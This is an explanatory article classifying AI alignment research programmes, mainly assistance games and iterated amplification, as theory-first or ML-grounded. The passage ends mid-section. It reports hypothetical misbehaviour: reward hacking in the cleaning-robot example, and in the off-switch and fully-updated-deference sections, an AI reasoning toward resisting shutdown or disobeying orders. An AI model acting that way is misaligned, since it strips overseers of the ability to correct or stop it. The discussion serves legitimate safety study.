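# Are assistance games, iterated amplification and debate theory-first or ML-grounded AI safety work?

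## What do "theory-first" and "ML-grounded" mean, and why does anyone count them?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. This definition follows the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that by alignment he meant that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". AI safety is broader and covers whatever might go badly with AI and what could be done about it.

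Most AI systems today are neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic that contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A procedure called gradient descent sets these numbers automatically. It measures the error in the network's output on some examples, works out which way each number should move to shrink that error, shifts them all slightly, and repeats. The people who train a network usually cannot tell from the numbers how it reaches its answers.

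Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system, or "agent", acts in an environment, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the designer leaves something important out of the reward function, the agent isn't rewarded for taking it into account.

Researchers have worked on alignment in two broad ways. Theory-first research starts from formal models or conceptual argument and does not depend on how AI systems are built today. ML-grounded research studies trained machine learning (ML) systems, usually neural networks, by experimenting on them.

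### Agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, in 2000 under another name (Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out its research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The agenda became known as agent foundations, which is the mathematical study of idealised reasoning and decision-making agents.

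The agenda begins with a doubt about testing. Soares and Fallenstein describe a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution, that was set to make an oscillator. It turned tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. A machine smarter than its designers might find far stranger solutions, so good behaviour in tests is weak grounds for confidence. Designers also need to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and why they should expect this system to solve it. The second question has to wait for a working design, but the first is a theoretical problem that people can study now.

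Soares and Fallenstein wanted an idealised description of intelligence in general, like the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an idealised solution, which was to build a tree of possible moves and backtrack through it. No computer can build the full tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to say why any practical shortcut deserves trust.

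One of their problems concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose an agent plays against a perfect copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying the agent's own, and so recommends betrayal. But the copy is bound to do the same as the agent, so this reasoning relies on outcomes that cannot occur. The problem is to work out what an ideal reasoner should hold fixed instead. A second problem, logical uncertainty, arises for a reasoner who knows exactly which machine is inside a box but has not worked out where the machine will drop a ball. Ordinary probability theory cannot describe this reasoner, because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows everything that follows from it. Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge,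 is the problem of how an agent can come to trust a successor smarter than itself when it cannot predict the successor's individual actions.

The agenda has a section on how a machine might learn human values from data. Still, its questions would be much the same whether the agent ran on a neural network or on something nobody has invented yet. This was deliberate, because the aim was to understand problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face.

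### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In contrast, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour by a machine-learning system that was badly designed or trained. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the result as a commonly cited taxonomy, drawn from a survey of 170 papers.

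A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates the five problems. It might knock over a vase to clean faster (a negative side effect). It might switch off its vision so it finds no mess (reward hacking). It has to treat stray candy wrappers and stray phones differently, even though it can rarely ask people what they want kept (scalable oversight). It should try mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

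Both documents ask how to keep a capable system from disrupting its surroundings, which makes their difference in approach easier to see. Soares and Fallenstein call this domesticity and treat it as a puzzle about intelligent agents in general. They ask how to tell an agent to leave the physical world alone when its own memory is physical. Amodei and colleagues propose a penalty that one could add to training. The naive version penalises the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the environment and an initial state. An agent trained that way would resist every change, including the changes other people make. A better version compares the future under the agent's behaviour with the future under a passive policy $\pi_{null}$, such as standing still. This can also go wrong, since a robot carrying a heavy box should not suddenly stop. They also suggest learning the penalty from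 many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid damaging the furniture.

Amodei and colleagues distinguished their work from MIRI's, which they described as more philosophical and not much focused on modern machine learning. Their own concern was "the empirical study of practical safety problems in modern machine learning systems". MIRI did not object to this description. It wrote in *New paper* (2016) that agent foundations starts with the least understood long-term problems, while *Concrete Problems* starts with the long-term problems that apply most readily to present systems.

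### Prosaic alignment

Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote *Concrete Problems* with five co-authors. In November 2016 he published an essay on what he called prosaic AI alignment, the task of aligning prosaic artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people do. It would be prosaic, in his sense, if somebody built it with more or less the machine-learning methods of the day and without any new idea about how intelligence works.

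Christiano thought the chance of prosaic AGI was greater than one in ten, and argued that this was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. If it came, he thought, reinforcement learning would probably produce it, and nobody had a method for making such a system pursue human wishes instead of an easily computed reward. He also saw little reason to wait, because the alignment proposals then available hardly depended on details such as the network's architecture. Some researchers at MIRI believed that aligning prosaic AGI was infeasible and that a deeper understanding of intelligence had to come first. Christiano answered that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, and that if this one had none, the world needed to know early, because it would then have to rely on coordination between AI developers.

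The essay is a theorist's argument that reports no experiments and trains no models, but it is entirely about trained machine-learning systems. That makes it hard to divide the field into theory-first and ML-grounded work.

### The dispute over early theory

People want to sort AI safety work this way because of a long-running complaint that the field spent its early years on abstract theory and was slow to take up deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks that took off in 2012. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) wrote that many alignment researchers were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". He was also very sceptical that MIRI's "abstract work on decision theory" would succeed. In *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, which reports interviews with people in the field, nine respondents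 worried about too much reliance on certain theoretical arguments, at least as much in the case for AI risk as in the research. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a summary of the same interviews, lists this among the most common criticisms and adds that there was no consensus.

A commenter in the 2026 online discussion *PSA* said that theorists had worked under "an assumption 5 years ago that AGI requires fundamental insights into intelligence", and that the success of large language models (LLMs, networks trained on huge amounts of text) had shown the assumption to be false. Another commenter, who spoke for the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, disagreed and said that many people in theoretical alignment "have long believed that LLMs could scale to AGI". This commenter pointed to their own text from ten years earlier.

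Some people accept much of this description but dispute the blame. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* notes that the pioneers started before deep learning took off. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher interviewed for *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, defended MIRI's approach by saying "we had no highly capable general-purpose models to do experiments on". That is a fair point about language models, but not about every kind of network. A commenter on the interviews replied that researchers could have begun attacking Go-playing networks soon after Leela Zero, a strong Go program, was released in 2017, and could have studied the inner workings of narrower networks without waiting for general ones.

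People count papers, citations, grants and researchers because "mostly" and "many" are claims about quantity. Historical accounts disagree about when the balance shifted from theory to empirical work. Burden et al. contrast "largely theoretical work pre-2014" with the growing empirical work that followed. The commenter who brought up Leela Zero dates the shift to around 2021, about seven years later, which is a large difference for such a young field. The accounts may differ partly because they mean different things by "empirical", and because several of the programmes that are hardest to label date from between 2014 and 2021.

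### Three tests

"Theory-first" and "ML-grounded" each combine several properties, and it helps to check them separately. The method test classifies work by whether it reaches its conclusions through proof and argument or through experiment. The target test classifies it by whether it is about idealised agents in general or trained neural networks. The evidence test classifies it by what it had produced by a given date: theorems, toy simulations, or results from trained networks.

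Agent foundations is theory-first in its method, target and evidence. It uses definitions, proofs and conceptual arguments to study the ideal reasoner. By the end of 2014, Soares and Fallenstein could cite as evidence a proof that one attractive way of assigning probabilities to logical statements cannot be computably approximated. They could also cite a model in which programs that read each other's source code achieve stable cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The model had a working implementation, but its programs reason by proof and were not trained on data.

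*Concrete Problems* is clearly ML-grounded by target. It is also ML-grounded by method, judging by the research it asks for. Its section on distributional shift, for instance, proposes training a state-of-the-art speech recogniser that can tell when it is likely to be wrong on noisy or accented speech. The evidence test is harder to apply, because the paper reports no new experiments. In June 2016 its evidence came from earlier work with learned systems, including one author's finding that training on several kinds of data helped a speech recogniser cope with unfamiliar kinds. With that reservation, the three tests agree here too.

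In other cases the tests disagree. Prosaic alignment, as Christiano first presented it, is theory-first by method and ML-grounded by target, and in 2016 it had no results of either kind, so the evidence test could not classify it. In July 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, by Taylor et al. (2016), on how to align advanced machine-learning systems, and planned to give it about half of its time. MIRI renamed its 2014 agenda "Agent Foundations" partly to distinguish the two, according to an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Sorting by organisation would count both agendas as theory-first, although the second is ML-grounded by target. Sorting by author is also unreliable, because Christiano co-authored both *Concrete Problems* and the proof about cooperating programs.

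In the dispute over early theory, Aschenbrenner's complaint about work "disconnected from actual ML models" is largely about method and evidence, while the reply in *PSA* is about target, specifically what theorists expected advanced AI to be made of. Both sides could be right about the same person, because a researcher can spend ten years proving theorems while believing that language models will scale to AGI. More counting will not settle the disagreement until the people doing it say which test they are using.

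A hybrid programme is theory-first by at least one of the three tests and ML-grounded by another. The candidates are assistance games, iterated amplification, debate and reward modeling, which researchers developed between 2016 and 2019. Researchers have described all four both with formal models and as ways to train learned systems, but the mixture differs, and the evidence test can give different results for the same programme in 2016 and 2019. Anyone who counts hybrids needs to state a labelling rule, which assigns each one to theory, to ML, to both in fractions, or to a separate class.

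## Are assistance games a theory of helpful machines or a way to train neural networks?

Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a technique for inferring people's reward functions from their behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two faults in the simple plan of using IRL to align a machine by having it watch people, infer what they value and pursue it. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward function of somebody who gets coffee every morning will want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of satisfying the person's reward function, whatever it turns out to be. The second and more serious fault is that IRL assumes people act as if no robot were there to learn from them. Somebody who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher,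 because a good one would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is. A good pupil would also ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

Their alternative was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. In a 2021 interview for AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest case of a wider class called assistance games.

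### The CIRL game

A CIRL game consists of these parts:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in.
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the human does $a^H$ and the robot does $a^R$.
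- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, $\theta$, describes what this particular human wants, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, which is the same for both players.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter. Both players know these probabilities.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

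Chance draws $s_0$ and $\theta$ at the start, and only the human sees $\theta$. At each step $t$ both players see the state, act, collect the reward and see what the other did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

In an assistance game, the human teaches and the robot learns because both get more reward that way, though there is no separate reward for teaching or learning as such. The definition also doesn't specify how the robot works inside, so the robot could be a search program, a table of probabilities or a neural network.

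### Why the robot needs only its belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which an agent sees only part of the state of the world and gets observations that give evidence about the rest. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, and updates it after every observation. For example, a cook might help a friend make dinner without knowing the recipe. The cook can see the ingredients on the counter, and each thing the friend reaches for makes some recipes more likely than others.

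Problems with two decision-makers who hold different private information are usually much harder, because each has to reason about everything the other may have seen. General algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. But in CIRL, the only private information is $\theta$, which the human learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule such as "if you want soup, chop tomatoes; if you want a sandwich, slice bread". The coordinator is a single agent solving a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so there are only $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states.

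An optimal agent in a POMDP can base its choices on its belief alone. Since $\theta$ is the only thing hidden here, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. The robot can therefore behave the same way after any two histories that leave it in the same state with the same belief.

The theorem simplifies the problem, but it is still hard to solve. With three possible actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, the coordinator has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, rules to choose from for the human at every step. Using a coordinator also assumes that the two players can agree on a strategy beforehand, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that nobody can program the human.

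### Paperclips and staples

In their worked example, a robot helps a person make office supplies. The person values $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples at $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, and the robot starts by treating every value of $\theta$ as equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

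Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that the human very slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth $2 \times 0.51 = 1.02$ and one of each is worth 1.00. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot then infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth $90 \times 0.51 = 45.9$ to this human. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot infers that $\theta$ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the items they make themselves but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

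The same comparison gives the whole range of $\theta$ in which the human should make one of each. Doing so brings in $1 + 50 = 51$ in total, whatever $\theta$ is. Two staples followed by 90 staples bring in $92(1-\theta)$, and two paperclips followed by 90 paperclips bring in $92\theta$. One of each is at least as good as both when

$$51 \geq 92(1-\theta) \quad \text{and} \quad 51 \geq 92\,\theta,$$

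which means that $\theta$ lies in $\left[\tfrac{41}{92}, \tfrac{51}{92}\right]$, or roughly between 0.446 and 0.554. The expert who ignores the robot makes one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

The robot has no reason to change its replies when the human plays this way. After two staples, its average estimate of $\theta$ is about 0.22, and 90 staples are still its best choice. After one of each, the estimate is 0.5, and 50 of each (worth 50) beats 90 of either (worth 45). The two strategies are therefore an equilibrium, which proves that expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects it. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the gain is small, with the pair earning about 69.3 under the teaching strategy and 69 under the expert one, but the theorem only needs one such game to exist. It also implies that people who build systems that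 learn from demonstrations should expect experienced users to stop behaving like the experts in the model.

### The 2016 experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried the idea in a simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then started again from a random square and had to collect reward by itself. A square's reward depended on 3 features of the map in some runs and 10 in others, and the researchers drew 500 random sets of feature weights. The robot estimated the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, an algorithm from 2008 that assumes people usually take good routes.

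In one condition the simulated human took the most rewarding route. In the other it chose the route $\tau$ that maximised

$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the reward along the route, where $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features the route passes through. The second penalizes routes whose feature totals differ from $\phi_\theta$, the totals the robot would expect from somebody with weights $\theta$. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward the human will give up to be informative. On one map with two good areas, the teaching route visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed, so the robot learned little about anything else.

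Teaching beat expert demonstration on every measure, including regret, which is the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of the reward weights instead of the true ones. Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the human as somewhat noisy. The robot learns nothing from a route if it assumes the human acts at random, and if it assumes the human is perfect, it cannot distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best route.

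In 2016, CIRL was a mathematical model with a small simulation, and the work did not involve training a neural network. The simulated robot estimated at most ten weights, and the human was also a program. People often assume that CIRL was a proposal for training neural networks, perhaps because IRL is a machine-learning technique and because the chatbots that came later are assistants.

### The off-switch game

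The same four researchers used a much smaller assistance game to study whether a machine would let people turn it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot is considering an action whose value to the human, $U_a$, it does not know. It can take the action, which yields $U_a$, switch itself off, which yields 0, or wait for the human, who either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot can disable the switch, so waiting means leaving the switch enabled.

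A rational human who knows $U_a$ allows the action when $U_a$ is positive and stops it when $U_a$ is negative. Waiting is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a, 0)]$, which is never less than $\max(\mathbb{E}[U_a], 0)$, the value of acting on the robot's own best guess. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot could book its owner an expensive hotel, and the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, the owner accepts in 60% of cases, for an average value of 30, and refuses in the rest, so asking is worth 18. A robot that was sure of the value would gain nothing by asking.

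The result depends on the human being reasonably competent. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $p$, regardless of the booking's value, asking is worth $18 - 26p$, and the robot does better to book without asking when $p$ is above about 31%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise points out that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone.

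Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that work by Soares and others on corrigibility, a machine's willingness to accept correction or shutdown, helped inspire the off-switch game. The agent in that work could learn nothing more about what it should value. The game adds a human whose behaviour provides evidence about this, which gives the robot a reason to wait.

### Fully updated deference

Researchers at MIRI doubted that uncertainty could provide this safety for long. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the objection with an AI that considers three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, equally likely to be the right one. The AI starts to optimise mostly for $U_1$ and then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that $U_1$ is wrong and that $U_2$ and $U_3$ now have a probability of one half each. Let $u_\Delta$ be the best compromise it could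 reach between the two, and let $v_2$ and $v_3$ be what people would achieve without the AI if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right. The AI prefers shutdown to the compromise if

$$\tfrac{1}{2}U_2(u_\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}U_3(u_\Delta) < \tfrac{1}{2}U_2(v_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}U_3(v_3).$$

This can hold even if people are much worse optimisers than the AI, because they would be working towards the right goal. But the AI can instead avoid shutdown, study people until it knows whether $U_2$ or $U_3$ is correct, and then optimise that function itself. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

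This does no harm if the AI ends up with the right values. The danger is that the possibilities it starts with do not include them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It could study people's taste in colours forever without starting to doubt that it should make paperclips.

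Hadfield-Menell largely accepted the logic when Filan put a version of it to him. He said the off switch would no longer be needed if the designers had set up the inference correctly and the AI were truly no longer uncertain. He added that human preferences may drift, so that the AI always has more to learn. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher and former student of Russell's, has made a similar reply. He compares the AI to the parents of a toddler who wishes in a tantrum that they were dead, a wish that good parents would not carry out. He also thinks that an AI with billions of years ahead of it would willingly spend a thousand of them learning a little more about human values. The essay *Updated deference is not a strong argument* focuses on Arbital's example and rejects the objection, but allows that the uncertainty approach may have other problems that nobody can solve.

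Christiano identified the crux in a comment on *Updated deference is not a strong argument*, which is that somebody still has to write down a learning procedure that gives the right answer once all the evidence is in. Many researchers expect to fail at this, and they want corrigibility because, unlike uncertainty about values, it would protect people when they do.

Hadfield-Menell's later work gives some support to this worry. With Smitha Milli and others, he studied a repeated off-switch game in which a person tells a robot which of ten actions to take and the robot may disobey. When the robot's model included everything the person cared about, a robot that weighed each order did better than one that always obeyed. When the researchers removed enough of the relevant features from the model, the robot became confidently wrong and could disobey in the first round. He told AXRP that weighing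 orders therefore suits a self-driving car, because its designers probably know the relevant features. Where designers don't know them, he said, plain obedience is safer, at least for a long initial period.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a different way for a robot to become unresponsive. Their robot helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. Placing the next block at the side is the only good move for shape A, but one of two equally good moves for shape B. If the robot assumes that people ignore it, seeing this move raises its belief in A from $b$ to at most $2b/(1+b)$. A robot that starts at 20% reaches only 33% and builds B. Whenever $b$ is below one third, a person who wants A cannot stop the robot from building B. A robot that expects the person to be teaching treats the same move as a deliberate signal and builds A. Other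 researchers have worried that a robot that expects teaching depends too heavily on people trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even if its model of people is inaccurate, it responds more readily to their actions than a robot that assumes people ignore it, and so gives them more control over the outcome.

### From recipes to Minecraft

For several years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, partly because the coordinator in the 2016 theorem has to consider every rule that it might give the human. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed this obstacle. The human knows $\theta$, and a planning algorithm has access to the robot's response to each human action, so the algorithm can compute the human's best action directly. This reduces the number of options at each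 step from $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}|\mathcal{A}^R|$ to $|\mathcal{A}^R|$.

They tested this on a cooking game in which the robot has to guess the recipe. With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four, the standard method ran out of memory. The solutions included some subtle teaching. A human who wanted soup reached for the tomatoes, while one who wanted a sandwich waited a turn, because picking up any ingredient might have misled the robot. The experiments used conventional POMDP solvers and no neural networks.

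Researchers began using neural networks in assistance games around 2020, when Woodward et al. and Shah et al. separately applied deep reinforcement learning to small ones. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a far larger game, modelled on the block-building computer game Minecraft. A player has a particular house in mind, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

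Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. A simulated human needed 200 building actions when working alone and 203 with the basic PPO assistant, which built 0% of the house. Extra rewards and training signals raised the assistant's share to only 7%. The researchers think PPO failed because the assistant had to learn how to guess the goal while also learning how to act on its guess, all from very noisy rewards. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. One fix they tried was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed. They noted that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might then stop the human from building to do the work itself.

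Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from planning. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. A neural network predicts the finished house and the human's next action, and a tree search uses these predictions to plan. This assistant built 27% of the structure and cut the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. Players were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would break the others.

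AssistanceZero trains a neural network by solving an assistance game, so these games can serve as a training method, but the evidence is limited in two ways. The simulator gave the network the true plan of each house as a training target, and nobody has a comparable record of what people really want in general. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots, because RLHF is hard to apply to a game with a second player. They left training language models to future work.

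### Guarantees in 2026

Theoretical work has continued alongside these experiments. AssistanceZero performs well in tests but has no proof that it plays close to optimally. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with such a proof. In the paper's model, the human and the assistant play the same short game $T$ times. In each round the human sees the current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward $r_t$. Preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to the players' behavior.

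They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the players' total reward with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight:

$$R^{\alpha}_T = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_H, \pi_A) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}\big)$$

Searching through all pairs of policies is impractical, since ten possible preferences and three actions each already give $3^{13}$, or about 1.6 million, pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that the search has the structure of a well-studied problem with diminishing returns, which fast methods can solve approximately. Their algorithms approach $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible reward. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from that level grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players share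 a codebook at the start, the total grows only as about $T^{1/2}$.

No efficient algorithm can improve on the 63% guarantee unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which hardly any computer scientist expects. This limit applies to every machine that plays such games, whatever it runs on. However, the guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed algorithm.

### Assistance games with language models

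The 2026 version of *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) still said that assistance games had "not yet been applied to modern LLM agents". Ma and colleagues attribute this to the definition of the game, which fixes $\theta$ permanently and requires a list of its possible values in advance. A person planning a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for twelve and later add that it must contain no dairy. Ma and colleagues therefore replace $\theta$ with a set of plain-language goals that can grow and shrink during a conversation. A language model proposes goals, drops unlikely ones and ranks the rest. These agents did better at shopping, household and coding tasks than agents that kept no explicit list of goals, but Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or converges.

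*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to deciding when an assistant should ask what the user means. The system keeps several guesses about the user's intention, simulates the answers to a possible question and asks it only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model that others had fine-tuned for the task, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often calculated that asking wasn't worthwhile.

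Both systems use the assistance game as a plan for organising calls to an existing language model, and neither trains anything. Their results come from experiments on trained networks, but those networks learned from other objectives.

### What to want and how to get it

Shah divides alignment into the questions of what an AI system should do and how to make it do that. Assistance games, which he has called "math poetry about what we want", answer the first with the idea that AI systems should behave more like assistants than like autonomous agents. Deep learning is an answer to the second. The two are mostly independent, so people can use deep learning to solve assistance games, as Shah has done.

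He stopped working on them because he thinks the second question is more pressing. Deep learning searches for a program that scores well in training, and the intelligence is in the program it finds. To provide the safety benefits of an assistance game, that program would have to be uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence. Many programs could score equally well, and researchers don't know how to make the search find one that reasons like this. He would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning algorithms. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, goes further and believes, with moderate confidence, that assistance games are mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning.

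Shah thinks ChatGPT, Claude and similar products bear out the prediction that useful AI would take the form of an assistant. But he doubts that the work on CIRL at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI did much to cause this. The sources offer limited support for his doubt, since AssistanceZero presents assistance games as a poorly studied alternative to the way developers train chatbots.

Hadfield-Menell's account is close to Shah's. He told AXRP that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. Researchers can use them to identify which kinds of interaction are likely to fail and which research is worth doing, such as better ways to estimate uncertainty about goals, but they are not a recipe for building AI. He expected near-term systems to benefit from having the formalism built in directly, but he did not think designing today's AI as the solution to an assistance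 game would meaningfully reduce existential risk. In his view, current methods of inference could not keep track of the right kinds of uncertainty in a system powerful enough to be dangerous.

### The three tests in 2019 and 2026

At the end of 2019, assistance games were theory-first by all three tests: method, target and evidence. The main conclusions came from proofs, and simulations illustrated them. The work studied an idealised human and an idealised robot. It had produced theorems, a grid world with ten features and a kitchen with a handful of recipes. The first deep-learning versions appeared right at the cut-off, and counting by preprint date might include one, but that would hardly change the picture. The programme was therefore not a hybrid, and it would count as machine learning only if the term covered any algorithm that learns from data, including one that estimates ten weights.

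By 2026 the programme as a whole is a hybrid, but most of its papers are easy to label. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove theorems about idealised players and train nothing, so their paper is theory-first by every test. Laidlaw and colleagues train neural networks and learn from experiments on them, so their paper is ML-grounded by every test, even though the game they solve comes from theory. The 2019 label still fits work from before 2020, because a neural network trained in 2025 does not change what kind of research the 2016 paper was.

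## Is iterated amplification a training method or an argument about an ideal?

Assistance games describe how a helpful machine would behave, but not how to train one. Christiano's iterated amplification instead starts with a training procedure for questions too hard for any person to answer or check alone.

Training needs a signal of how well a model is doing. A program can determine who won a game of Go, and people can label photographs. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) wanted a signal for tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a city's transit system. People could wait ten years to see how a new transit system performs, but a model would learn very slowly from such feedback. They could instead train the model on something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but the model may then learn to manipulate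 users to raise its scores.

### The loop

The procedure involves a person, H, and a model, X. Given a question $Q$, H thinks of a subquestion $Q_1$ that would help and gets an answer $A_1$ from a copy of X. H repeats this a fixed number of times and then writes an answer $A$ to the original question. Christiano and colleagues call H and the copies together $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. X is then trained to produce $A$ directly from $Q$.

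To choose between two transit designs, H might ask which is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable. The hope is that X learns these judgements along with the facts.

At first X answers at random, so it can't help H, who can answer only easy questions. X learns to imitate those answers. H can then leave the easy parts to X and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. This can continue as long as H working with several copies of X does slightly better than X alone. Ten copies that together do 10% better than one would be enough.

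It would be expensive to have a person produce every training example, so four processes run side by side:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the researchers record every subquestion and answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would do.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to imitate those answers.

H′ needs far fewer examples than X would, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. Once trained, X answers questions directly, without using copies of itself, and it may have learned a method quite different from H's.

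### Sixty-four shuffles

One of the 2018 tasks is about a permutation $\sigma$, a fixed way of shuffling 64 items. If an item is in position $x$, one shuffle takes it to $\sigma(x)$, and $k$ shuffles take it to $\sigma^k(x)$. The model has to work out where the item ends up. H splits the problem by halving $k$:

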